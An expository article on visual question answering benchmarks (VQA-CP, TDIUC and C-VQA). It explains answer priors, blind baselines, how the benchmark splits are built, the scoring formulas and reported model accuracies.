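# VQA-CP, TDIUC and C-VQA as tests of generalisation in visual question answering

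## Visual question answering, answer priors and shifts between training and test

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image. For example, a system shown a photograph of a street and asked "What colour is the bus?" should answer "red" if the bus is red. Research on the task began in earnest in late 2014. It appealed to computer vision researchers because one set of questions could cover much of their field, including finding objects, counting them, naming colours and recognising what someone is doing. Scores rose quickly, but it was unclear what they measured, because many questions have an answer so likely that a system can guess it without the image.

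Three benchmarks of 2017 and 2018 address that doubt. In VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors), the common answers differ between training and test. TDIUC (the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge) gives every kind of question equal weight in the final score. In C-VQA (Compositional VQA), the test questions and answers combine known words in new ways. Researchers use all three as tests of generalisation. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2019), in *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models*, also took success on VQA-CP to suggest that a system overcomes the biases of its training set. Whether that inference holds depends on what each benchmark changes.

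### The task, the score and the models

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its standard form. Its dataset, now known as VQA v1, contains 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Online workers wrote three questions per image and were told to stump a "smart robot" with something any human could answer. Ten other workers then answered each question. Almost nine in ten answers are a single word, which makes automatic marking practical.

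Since people disagree, the marking rule gives partial credit. If *n* of the ten annotators gave a certain answer, a model that gives the same answer scores

accuracy = min(*n* / 3, 1).

The official figure averages this over the ten ways of leaving one annotator out. An answer that two people gave earns 0.6, one that three gave earns 0.9, and one that four or more gave earns full marks. People scored 83.3% by this rule, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling. *Natural Language Understanding and Inference with MLLM in Visual Question Answering* (2024) points out that "yes" and "no" can both score highly on the same question. If six annotators say "yes" and four say "no", a model earns full marks for either answer. Yes/no questions make up 38% of VQA v1. Kafle and Kanan (2016) concluded in *Visual Question Answering* that substantial problems remained with the metric.

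The older models choose from a fixed list of answers, often the 1,000 most frequent in the training data. One network turns the image into numbers, another does the same for the question, and a third stage combines the two and picks an answer. The models that are repeatedly compared on the three benchmarks differ mainly in how they combine the image and the question. Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) use the question to weight regions of the image, then do so again in a second pass. Neural Module Networks (NMN) parse the question and assemble a network from small specialised parts, such as a dog detector. Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB), which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, approximates the product of every image feature with every question feature. Bottom-Up and Top-Down attention (UpDn), the 2017 winner, detects objects, then weights their regions by relevance to the question. Bilinear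 Attention Networks (BAN) relate every region to every word.

Two other models became known for their results on synthetic scenes of simple geometric shapes. The Memory, Attention and Composition network (MAC) runs a chain of cells, each of which holds a current operation and an intermediate result. The Relation Network (RN) processes regions in pairs and adds up the results. Shrestha and colleagues built RAMEN (Recurrent Aggregation of Multimodal Embeddings Network) for both photographs and synthetic scenes. It attaches the question to each region, processes all regions with one shared network, and then processes the results in sequence.

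### Guessing without the image

An answer prior is how often each answer occurs for a given kind of question, regardless of the image. These priors are strong in VQA v1. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, report that the answer is "yes" for 79% of questions that begin "Is there a". Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" is correct for 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%.

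Some of this comes from how the workers wrote their questions. They could see the photograph, and people seldom ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does. Some also reflects regularities in the world, such as most bananas being yellow.

A blind model sees the question but not the image, so its score measures how well a model can guess without looking. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues tested several on VQA v1. Answering "yes" every time scored 29.7%, giving the most popular answer for the question's first few words scored 37.5%, and a neural network that read the whole question scored 50.4%. Adding the image to the same network raised its score by about seven points, to 57.8%. The effect of adding the image varied widely by question type. In a simpler pair of models, it raised accuracy on "what sport" questions from 38% to 81% but lowered it slightly on "how many" questions, from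 44% to 40%.

People who answered without the image scored 40.8%, about ten points below the blind network, so common sense cannot explain all of the network's success. The network had also learned patterns specific to this dataset, presumably including the wording its annotators preferred.

A model that exploits a prior is following a shortcut, a rule that predicts answers well in the training data without doing what the question asks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that work on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the network learned position instead of shape. It did well on new pictures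 with the same layout, where either rule would have scored well, but did no better than random guessing when the layout changed.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, use the narrower term "non-visual shortcut" for any pattern that makes the image redundant in a task designed to measure visual understanding. The term excludes shortcuts that depend on the image, such as recognising a cow by the grass under it, and blind models cannot reveal those. A high blind score shows that answers can be guessed without the image, but it does not prove that a sighted model guesses, since that model may reach the same answers by using the image.

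Researchers still regularly use blind tests, and *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces its own image-removal check back through VQA-CP and the second VQA dataset. Results vary a great deal by benchmark. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that when the media were removed from its 522 tasks, GPT-6-astra passed only four on all three attempts.

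The reasons models can answer visual questions without the images have also partly changed. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, without the images. A text-only model trained on some of MMMU's questions gained little on the rest, and they attribute GPT-4o's result mostly to knowledge from pretraining. The benchmarks of 2017 and 2018 instead targeted the answer statistics that a model learns from a dataset's training split.

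### Balanced pairs in VQA v2

Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the answer priors in the dataset itself. For each image, question and answer in VQA v1, they showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both images in such a pair, so it must get at least one wrong.

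They balanced question by question to spread out P(A | Q), the distribution of answers given the question. Evening out only P(A), the overall distribution of answers, would leave answers correlated with questions. "Yes" and "no" could be equally common across a whole dataset while questions beginning "Is there a clock" still had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, as they do in VQA v1.

The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 443,000 training, 214,000 validation and 453,000 test examples. The entropy of the answer distributions, a measure of their spread, rose by 56% on average across question types. A blind model trained on the old data scored 48.2% on the old validation set and 41.4% on the new one. When trained on the full new data, it scored 43.0% on the new set. The priors were therefore weaker but still helped considerably. Workers had found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions,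 for example because bananas that are not yellow are rare in images. In about 9% of cases, the majority answer for the new image was the same as the old one.

### Why a random split rewards memorised priors

VQA v2 kept the usual arrangement in which examples fall into training and test sets without regard to their answers. Whatever priors survive the balancing are therefore the same on both sides. Write *t* for a question's first words, its prefix, and *a\**(*t*) for the most common training answer to questions with that prefix. Counting one correct answer per question, a model that always gives *a\**(*t*) has the expected accuracy

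Σ*ₜ* P_test(*t*) · P_test(*a\**(*t*) | *t*).

Under a random split, P_test(*a* | *t*) is close to P_train(*a* | *t*), so the most common training answer for a prefix is also the best guess on the test set when only the prefix is known.

Answer priors also raise the accuracy of models that use the image. Suppose a model recognises what it needs in a fraction *s* of the images for prefix *t* and gives the training majority answer, *a\**(*t*), for the rest. If its failures are independent of the correct answer, its accuracy on that prefix is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*, where *p* is the share of test questions with the prefix whose answer is *a\**(*t*). For "Is there a" in VQA v1, *p* is 0.79, so a model that recognises nothing scores 79%, and one that recognises what it needs half the time scores 89.5%. If the training majority answer were never correct in the test set, *p* would be zero and the same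 two models would score 0% and 50%.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) argue for VQA-CP on the grounds that, under a random split, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from connecting words to images or from memorising priors. This is a problem with measurement. Using a prior can still be sensible, and they suggest that future models should fall back on what is usual (the sky is blue, grass is green) when the visual evidence is weak.

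### Three things a test can change

Let P(V, Q, A) be the joint distribution of a dataset's images, questions and answers. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same P(V, Q, A) as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, add that the difference should lie in features irrelevant to the task, since a robust model should not depend on them.

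VQA-CP changes the distribution of answers A given the question prefix T, P(A | T), between training and test. For example, "white" may be a frequent answer to questions beginning "What color is the" in training but rare or missing in the test set. VQA-CP does not alter the overall range of photographs.

TDIUC changes how much each type of question counts towards the score. Ordinary accuracy is Σ*ₖ* P(*k*) · acc(*k*), where P(*k*) is the proportion of test questions that belong to task *k* and acc(*k*) is the accuracy on that task, so frequent tasks dominate. TDIUC's main metric gives each of its twelve tasks a weight of 1/12 instead. The dataset's training and test examples come from a random 70/30 split, so priors that hold within a task in training also hold in the test set, and TDIUC is not strictly an out-of-distribution benchmark.

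The C-VQA test set contains combinations of concepts that never occur together in the training data. For example, the test set pairs "plate" with "red", while the training data includes only plates of other colours and other red things.

The literature does not always distinguish these. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) classes both C-VQA and VQA-CP as diagnostics of "Composition". The phrase "question type" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In VQA-CP it means one of 65 prefixes, such as "how many" or "what color is the", while in TDIUC it means one of twelve tasks, such as counting, scene classification or positional reasoning. Questions with the same opening words can belong to different tasks, as "What is the girl doing?" and "What is to the left of the man?" do, and a single task can include several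 prefixes, as counting does with "how many" and "how many people are in". Shrestha and colleagues use "question type" in both senses within a few lines. Below, "prefix" refers to the opening words and "task type" to TDIUC's categories.

### Ten questions, split three ways

A pool of ten questions illustrates the differences. Nine have the form "What colour is the X?", where X is a plate, a stop light or a cone, and each object is red once, green once and white once. The tenth is "Which light is on?", with the answer "red". Each of the ten represents a hundred photographs, so a random split puts some of every kind in both the training and test sets.

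The last two columns give the expected accuracy of two rules that guess the answers to the test set's colour questions without using the image. The first guesses by prefix, drawing a colour in proportion to its frequency among all the "what colour" answers in training. The second guesses by object, drawing only from the colours that the named object had in training. A model that correctly identified colours from the image would score 100% in every row.

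| Style of split | Colour questions in the test set | Colour answers in training | Colour answers in test | Guess by prefix | Guess by object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | every pair of "what colour" and "red" | half green, half white | all red | 0% | 0% |
| C-VQA | plate–red, stop light–green, cone–white | a third each | a third each | 33% | 0% |
| TDIUC | a random 30% of each kind | a third each | a third each | 33% | 33% |

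The VQA-CP-style split keeps "Which light is on?" in training so that "red" occurs there as an answer. Without that question, the test would measure whether a model can produce an answer it was never taught. The split changes the prior and also makes the test combinations new, since no training question pairs a plate with "red". That novelty may be why surveys group VQA-CP with C-VQA.

In the C-VQA-style split, the colour prior stays the same, so guessing by prefix works exactly as well as before. Guessing by object fails because the plates are green or white in training and red in the test set. The split changes a narrower prior, the one tied to the object.

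The TDIUC-style split leaves both blind rules intact and changes how accuracy is averaged. A model that answers every colour question correctly and every light question wrongly has an ordinary accuracy of 90%, but only 50% when the two kinds of question are weighted equally. Equal weighting can also make a model look better than it is. A model that guesses colours at 33% and answers "red" to every light question has an ordinary accuracy of 40% and an equally weighted accuracy of 67%, because the rare questions are also the predictable ones. Equal weights correct for the number of questions in each task but not for predictable answers within a task, for which Kafle and Kanan introduced a separate, normalised version of the metric.

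The pool is simpler than the real C-VQA in one respect. *C-VQA* (Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017) reports that the answer distributions for a given question prefix shifted significantly between training and test. For example, the most frequent answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in test. The VQA-CP paper (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues), from the same year and with the same first author, reports that C-VQA's distributions do not change much. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the earlier one is right, a model's drop in performance on C-VQA reflects both new combinations and changed priors.

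## VQA-CP: changing which answers are common

Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP entirely from the questions and photographs in the two versions of the VQA dataset. They sorted each version's questions into new training and test sets, and called the resulting datasets VQA-CP v1 and VQA-CP v2. No test question shares both its prefix and its correct answer with a training question, so a model that has learned only which answers usually follow a prefix should get every test question wrong.

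### Sorting the questions

The authors first merged the training and validation questions of the original dataset. They could not use its official test questions, because the sorting depends on the answers and the test answers are not public.

They then grouped the questions by prefix and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if the answer to both is "white". "What color is the dog?" with the answer "black" is in a different group. Each group goes as a whole to either training or test, by a greedy procedure, meaning one that makes the best choice at each step and never revisits it:

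1. Take the next group and put it in the test set, unless it is already in training.
2. List the words in the prefixes and answers of the test groups that no training group contains yet.
3. Among the groups without a place, find the one that contains the most words on this list, and put it in training.
4. Repeat until the test set has about a third of the data, then put all remaining groups in training.

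The second and third steps keep the test vocabulary familiar.

Suppose the procedure starts with the pool of ten questions described earlier and puts the three "What colour is the" questions whose answer is "red" in the test set. The green and white groups have the same prefix, so one of them, say green, goes to training. The test set now has three of the ten questions, which is close enough to a third, so the white group and "Which light is on?" also go to training. The result is the VQA-CP-style split in the earlier table.

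The real datasets have these approximate sizes:

| | Training images | Training questions | Test images | Test questions | Test question words found in training | Test answers among the top 1,000 in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v1 | 118,000 | 245,000 | 87,000 | 125,000 | 98.04% | 95.07% |
| VQA-CP v2 | 121,000 | 438,000 | 98,000 | 220,000 | 99.01% | 95.72% |

Later papers sometimes get these details wrong. The survey *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) gives the v1 sizes as those of VQA-CP in general. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, give an example in which 80% of bananas are yellow in training and 20% in the test set. But the original procedure puts all "What color is the" questions with the answer "yellow" in the same split, so the other split has none.

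The separation applies only within a prefix. "How many", "how many people are" and "how many people are in" count as three separate prefixes, so the answer "2" can be in the training set for one and the test set for another.

The procedure also splits questions without regard to which photograph they belong to. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, count 82,783 training and 40,504 validation photographs in VQA v2, or about 123,000 in total. VQA-CP v2 has about 121,000 photographs in training and 98,000 in the test set, so at least 96,000 must be in both. Because nearly every test photograph also appears in training, with different questions, unfamiliar images cannot explain a low score.

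### What the sorting does to the training data

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes the split with a causal diagram in which S is the set, training or test, that a question belongs to. In VQA v2, S is independent of the image, the question and the answer. In VQA-CP, arrows lead to S from the prefix T and the answer A. The paper says that the groups were assigned to the two sets at random, whereas the original VQA-CP paper describes the greedy procedure, but S depends on the prefix and answer in both accounts.

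This dependence changes more than the priors. Let *w*(*t*, *a*) be 1 if the group with prefix *t* and answer *a* is in training, and 0 if it is in the test set. For a question *q* with prefix *t* and an image *v*, Bayes' rule gives

P(*a* | *q*, *v*, S = train) = P(*a* | *q*, *v*) · *w*(*t*, *a*) / Σ*_b* P(*b* | *q*, *v*) · *w*(*t*, *b*).

The sorting does little harm when the image makes the answer obvious, because the answer is right whichever set the question goes into. It does more harm when the image is unclear. Suppose that for dim photographs of pale plates the answer is "white" 60% of the time and "grey" 40% of the time. If the "white" group goes to the test set, every such question left in training has the answer "grey", and a model that fits its training data perfectly will learn that pale plates in dim light are always grey.

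The change in common answers is extreme for question prefixes that have only two. If the "yes" group for "is there a" is in the test set, almost all the training answers to that prefix are "no".

Agrawal and colleagues hypothesised that a model which answers by connecting words to what is in the image should recognise black at test time even if "white" was the usual answer in training. They took a good score as evidence of this visual grounding. The inference assumes that nobody designs a model around the split itself, but *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* found that many later methods exploit the fact that the split's training and test priors are roughly inverse.

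### How far the scores fell

The authors trained and tested each model on the ordinary split and again on VQA-CP. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the prefix | 35.13 | 8.39 | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Blind network | 48.23 | 20.16 | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Simple network with the image | 54.40 | 23.51 | 51.61 | 19.73 |
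| NMN | 54.83 | 29.64 | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| SAN | 55.86 | 26.88 | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 60.97 | 34.39 | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The first row should be zero on VQA-CP, because the most common training answer for a prefix is never the official answer to a test question with that prefix. The authors attribute the nonzero scores to disagreement among annotators. If nine annotators said "yes" and one said "no", then "no" still earns 0.3. On the yes/no questions of VQA-CP v1, the first-row baseline scored 14.70%, about what it would get if half the questions had one dissenting annotator.

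The blind network scored higher because it takes the whole question as input. It can presumably learn to associate a word with an answer in questions with one prefix and apply that association to questions with another, and the split does not prevent this.

The models that use the image lost between 23 and 32 points. The simple network lost the most, which the authors suggest is because the others have stronger visual processing, such as attention to parts of the image. Losses also varied by type of answer. On v2, MCB fell from 77.91% to 41.01% on yes/no questions and from 37.47% to 11.96% on questions answered with a number, but only from 51.76% to 40.57% on the rest. No model in the table reached 42% on the yes/no questions of either version. A coin toss would score at least 50%, so the models were systematically giving the wrong answer.

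On VQA-CP v1, every model's accuracy on questions beginning "is there a" dropped by about 70 points. The answer to most of these questions in VQA v1 is "yes", but the sorting put the "yes" group in the test set. In training, the models saw the prefix with the answer "no", and they repeated that answer at test time. All the models also lost more than ten points on questions beginning "what sport is", "what room is" and "how many people are".

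The ranking of SAN and NMN also changed. SAN beats NMN by 1.0 points on VQA v1 and 0.4 on VQA v2, but NMN beats SAN by 2.8 and 2.5 points on the corresponding versions of VQA-CP. A ranking on the ordinary split is therefore a poor guide to which of two similar models will do better when the priors change. NMN's drop in accuracy on VQA-CP surprised the authors because its modular design should help it recombine what it has learned. They suggest that the cause is an extra network in NMN that encodes the whole question and can pick up priors, but they did not test this.

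### GVQA

Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA), to cope with changed priors. They started from the idea that a question contains information about both what to look for in the image and what kind of answer would make sense. For "What color is the plate?", a model should look at the plate and answer with a colour. They argued that most models do not separate the two. Such a model learns from question-answer pairs that plates are often white, and later relies on this more than on the plate in the image.

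GVQA separates recognising what is in the image from predicting what type of answer the question needs. The visual concept classifier receives the image and the question without its prefix, so it cannot associate the prefix with an answer. It uses SAN's two passes of attention to find the relevant region and then runs about 2,000 small classifiers, each of which detects one concept, such as "bus" or "red". The answer cluster predictor receives the whole question but not the image, and chooses one of 50 clusters of answers, such as colours. A final network combines the two outputs. If the classifier detects "black", "dog" and "furry" and the predictor chooses colours, the answer is "black".

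Training the concept classifiers needs negative examples, but questions seldom mention what is absent from an image. The authors therefore assumed that a region has at most one main object and that an object has at most one main attribute of each kind, so a red bus can also be used as an example of something that is not blue.

For yes/no questions, a grammatical rule instead extracts the concept to check, such as "green" from "Is the cone green?". A separate network then answers "yes" or "no" depending on whether the concept classifier detected that concept.

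GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, the model it is based on. On v1, GVQA scored 39.23% and SAN 26.88%. Almost all of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where accuracy on v2 rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, GVQA gained only 0.40 points on v2 and 0.16 on v1.

Even the yes/no result on v2 is close to chance. Guessing the most common training answer is wrong for these questions by design, but it still scores 19.36% because annotators disagree on some of them. If a wrong answer scores about 19% on average and a right one scores 100%, a coin toss scores about 60%. The same calculation gives about 57% on v1, where GVQA reached 64.72%. So on v2, GVQA mostly stopped repeating the training answer, and its score is little evidence that it could find the right answer in the image.

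The authors replaced GVQA's parts one at a time on v1 to see which of them mattered:

- With an ordinary network in place of the rule that extracts the concept from a yes/no question, overall accuracy fell to 27.28%, roughly SAN's level.
- When the concept classifier received the whole question, prefix included, accuracy fell to 33.55%.
- With an ordinary network in place of the answer cluster predictor, accuracy was 39.40%, slightly higher than before.

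Treating plausible answers separately did not improve the full model's accuracy. The predictor chose the right cluster only 54.06% of the time. For a photograph of a pasta dish and the question "What is the most prominent ingredient?", the concept classifier found both pasta and carrots, but the predictor chose a cluster of vegetables and GVQA answered "carrots". The authors kept the predictor because it makes errors like this one easy to trace.

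Removing the prefix helps other models too. SAN gained 1.36 points on VQA-CP v2 when trained without prefixes. *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (2023) found that UpDn and LXMERT, a pretrained model, did better on VQA-CP v2 when trained on only the later part of each question. A blind model, which receives no image, also did better, so its gain cannot have come from better use of the image.

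On the ordinary splits, GVQA scored lower than SAN, by 4.74 points on VQA v1 and 3.78 on VQA v2. The authors expected this because SAN can exploit priors in these splits that GVQA's design makes hard to learn. The smaller gap on v2, where the priors are weaker, fits their explanation. GVQA beat SAN by 3.14 points on v2's yes/no questions, but scored about nine points lower on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number.

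The authors created three more versions of VQA-CP v2 with different random seeds to check that the result did not depend on one lucky split. GVQA beat SAN on all four versions, by an average of 7.14 points (standard error 1.36). The advantage ranged from 4.8 to 11.1 points, so a difference of a few points on a single split deserves some caution.

### Whether using priors is an error

A system that has learned that the sky is usually blue will answer more questions correctly than one that has not, and it seems odd to count this knowledge against it. *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (Kil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most common answer to "What color is the banana?" is "yellow" in VQA-CP v2's training set and "green" in its test set. A model that calls a badly lit banana yellow is following a rule that works in most kitchens. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA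 expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) objects that such artificial shifts do not reflect real-world tendencies and lead researchers to build unsuitable models.

Part of what people call a prior is uncontroversially useful. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the good context in a question, such as "what color" calling for a colour, from the bad bias of tying bananas to yellow. *MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar line between positive and negative bias, and criticises methods that penalise every link between questions and answers, since a model needs some of those links to do the task. VQA-CP leaves the useful kind mostly intact, because the right answer to a colour question is still a colour. The dispute is whether a model should favour one colour over another before it has looked at the image.

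Some priors reflect the world and others reflect how people write questions, a distinction that *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) also draws. The argument that priors are knowledge applies to the first kind but hardly to the second. Nor does it apply to the habit of answering "no" to questions that begin "is there a", which models learned from the way VQA-CP v1 divides the questions.

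Agrawal and colleagues wanted models to try the image first and fall back on priors when unsure, rather than do without priors entirely. GVQA cannot do this, and they left it to future work. They found that GVQA and SAN complement each other. Always picking the better of the two models' answers would give 61.96% accuracy on VQA v2, compared with 56.68% for picking between two separately trained copies of SAN. Combining the confidences of GVQA and SAN gave a much smaller advantage, with 52.96% against 52.45% for two SANs.

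A model that followed their proposal would still lose many points on VQA-CP, because its guesses would be right less often. The earlier formula for a model that guesses when it fails to recognise something can estimate the loss. The model scores *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*, where *s* is the fraction of questions it answers from the image and *b* is the success rate of its guesses, taken to be the blind network's accuracy. MCB scored 59.71% on VQA v2, where *b* is 43.01%, which implies that *s* is about 0.29. With the same *s*, it would score 40.6% on VQA-CP v2, where *b* is 15.95%, but it actually scored 36.33%. For SAN, the predicted score is 29.2% and the actual score is 24.96%.

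This estimate is rough, partly because the questions a model can answer from the image may also be easier or harder to guess. Still, it suggests that MCB would have lost about 19 of the 23 points even if a prior had never overruled a clear image. The fall in scores is therefore weak evidence that models override the information they extract from images, and better evidence that they extract little, since by this estimate the image supplied the answer to fewer than a third of the questions.

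Kervadec and colleagues proposed a test that can detect reliance on priors without first training a model on unnatural ones. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, keeps the training set of GQA, a large dataset of automatically generated questions about photographs. It groups the test questions by context, such as the colour of roses, and reports accuracy separately for common and rare answers. Blue counts as rare for roses, and red for violets. They trained UpDn once on a balanced set of questions and once on the full, unbalanced set. Ordinary accuracy differed by only 0.9 points, but accuracy on rare answers was 3.5 to 6.3 points lower with unbalanced training, depending on the cutoff for "rare".

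Agrawal and colleagues' proposal also assumes that a model will use a clear image when it has one, but training does not guarantee this. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) points out that if the answer to "What color is the sky?" is always "blue" in training, a model can learn to ignore the image with little penalty.

Recent models still have this problem in some cases. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that models had 2.12% accuracy when counting the legs of animals in pictures altered to show three or five legs. A simple classifier given the output of the models' vision components reached 95.26% accuracy on leg counting. That output contained the information needed to count the legs, but the models' answers relied on prior knowledge about animals.

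Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested more directly whether models weigh images against priors. They showed eleven open models images that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They blurred the images or added noise, and modelled the log-odds that an answer would match the image as a weighted sum of the image's clarity and the strength of the model's prior. For ten of the eleven models, clearer images and weaker priors both reliably made answers more likely to match the image, which is the behaviour Agrawal and colleagues wanted. However, the two factors explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in held-out data. The models also followed their priors in 18 to 36% of the conflicts, so an unclear image is far from the only reason they do so.

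Models can make fewer such errors and still keep the knowledge behind their priors. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) tests models on rare but real scenes, such as a black swan, where the usual answer is wrong. Its training method, MAPS, improved accuracy on these scenes in all six models tested, while a separate measure of their prior knowledge changed little.

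## TDIUC: giving every kind of question equal weight

Kafle and Kanan built TDIUC because a single accuracy figure can hide a model's weaknesses. In VQA v1, a 15% improvement on questions that begin "Is" or "Are" raises overall accuracy by more than five points, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly raises it by only 4.1 points. Reasoning well about positions adds little to a model's overall accuracy because people ask about colours far more often.

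### The questions and their sources

TDIUC has 1,654,167 questions about 167,437 photographs. It has only 1,618 distinct answers.

| Task type | Example | Questions | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | Is there a cat in the image? | 657,134 | 2 |
| Absurd | A question about something that is not in the image | 366,654 | 1 |
| Colour | What color is the man's tie? | 195,564 | 16 |
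| Counting | How many horses are there? | 164,762 | 16 |
| Subordinate object recognition | What kind of furniture is in the picture? | 93,555 | 385 |
| Scene recognition | What room is this? | 66,706 | 83 |
| Positional reasoning | What is to the left of the man on the sofa? | 38,326 | 1,300 |
| Sport recognition | What are they playing? | 31,644 | 12 |
| Other attributes | What shape is the clock? | 28,676 | 625 |
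| Activity recognition | What is the girl doing? | 8,530 | 13 |
| Sentiment | How is she feeling? | 2,095 | 54 |
| Utility and affordance | What object can be used to break glass? | 521 | 187 |

Object presence and absurd questions make up 62% of the dataset. There are about 1,260 presence questions for every utility question.

A program wrote 78% of the questions from existing annotations, almost all of them from COCO. If the annotators of a COCO photograph had marked three horses, the program could fill in the template "How many ... are there?" and record the answer "three". Another 22% came from older datasets, 49,990 from VQA v1 and 310,225 from Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs. Twelve trained volunteers wrote the remaining 937, because templates could not produce good questions about feelings or the uses of objects.

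Kafle and Kanan tried to avoid ambiguous questions. Their program generated questions about whether an object was present, or how many there were, only if the objects covered at least 2,000 pixels, roughly a 45-by-45 square. It generated questions about furniture only if the image contained a single kind, and about sport only if all the equipment belonged to one sport. Questions from VQA v1 were included only if at least five annotators agreed on the answer. These rules make the marking more reliable, but they also remove many cluttered or borderline images, so TDIUC is probably easier than an unfiltered set of questions on the same tasks.

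For object presence, exactly half the answers are "yes". Questions with the answer "no" tend to be about objects related to something in the image. A street scene with cars is more likely to get "Is there a truck?" than "Is there a couch?", which would be easy to answer from the setting alone.

TDIUC's questions about COCO photographs follow COCO's own division into training and validation images, and Kafle and Kanan split the other images at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Neither rule depends on the answers, so the answer priors within each task type are about the same in the training and test data. *Question Type Guided Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2018) reports 1,115,299 training questions, or 67% of the total. No photograph appears in both the training and test data, whereas nearly every test photograph in VQA-CP v2 also appears in training.

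### Five ways to compute a score

Let *nₖ* be the number of test questions of type *k*, *aₖ* the accuracy on them, and *K* the number of types, here 12. Simple accuracy counts every question equally:

A = Σ*ₖ* *nₖaₖ* / Σ*ₖ* *nₖ*.

Mean-per-type accuracy (MPT) counts every type equally. It has an arithmetic and a harmonic version:

arithmetic MPT = (1/*K*) Σ*ₖ* *aₖ*

harmonic MPT = *K* / Σ*ₖ* (1/*aₖ*).

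Suppose a dataset has two question types, one with 95% of the questions, and a model scores 90% on the large type and 10% on the small one. Its simple accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86%. Its arithmetic MPT is 50% and its harmonic MPT is 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 18%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest score, so it is high only when a model does reasonably well on every type.

Normalised MPT (N-MPT) also corrects for common answers within a type. Let *Mₖ* be the set of distinct correct answers to the test questions of type *k*, and let *aₖₘ* be the accuracy on those whose correct answer is *m*. The normalised accuracy for the type is

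*āₖ* = (1/|*Mₖ*|) Σ*ₘ* *aₖₘ*,

and N-MPT is the arithmetic or harmonic mean of the twelve *āₖ*. The most common answer to a counting question in TDIUC is "two". A model that always says "two" scores 36.19% on counting before normalisation and 6.25% after it, because it is right about one answer out of sixteen.

Arithmetic mean-per-type (MPT) accuracy is the accuracy a model should get if all 12 question types were equally common and the questions within each type stayed the same. This reweighting doesn't change how common each answer is within a type, so guessing "two" on counting questions works as well as it did before. A high arithmetic MPT is therefore no evidence that a model can cope when those answer frequencies change.

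N-MPT comes closer to such evidence. It estimates accuracy on a test where every answer within a question type is equally common. This changes the priors, but less than VQA-CP does. The most common training answer becomes no better a guess than any other, whereas in VQA-CP it is usually wrong.

### What the first models scored

Kafle and Kanan trained each model below on TDIUC. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain four-layer network that receives the image and question features side by side. Recurrent Answering Units (RAU) run a complete question-answering step several times, each time using the previous result. The first baseline is given each question's task type and always outputs that type's most common answer.

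| Model | Simple accuracy | Arithmetic MPT | Arithmetic N-MPT | Harmonic MPT | Harmonic N-MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the type | 51.15 | 31.11 | 15.63 | 17.53 | 0.83 |
| Blind linear model | 62.74 | 39.31 | 21.46 | 25.93 | 8.42 |
| Linear model with the image | 69.53 | 55.25 | 29.47 | 44.13 | 14.99 |
| MLP | 81.07 | 60.87 | 31.36 | 42.80 | 9.46 |
| NMN | 79.56 | 62.59 | 34.00 | 51.87 | 16.67 |
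| MCB without attention | 79.20 | 65.75 | 39.81 | 58.03 | 24.77 |
| MCB with attention | 81.86 | 67.90 | 42.24 | 60.47 | 27.28 |
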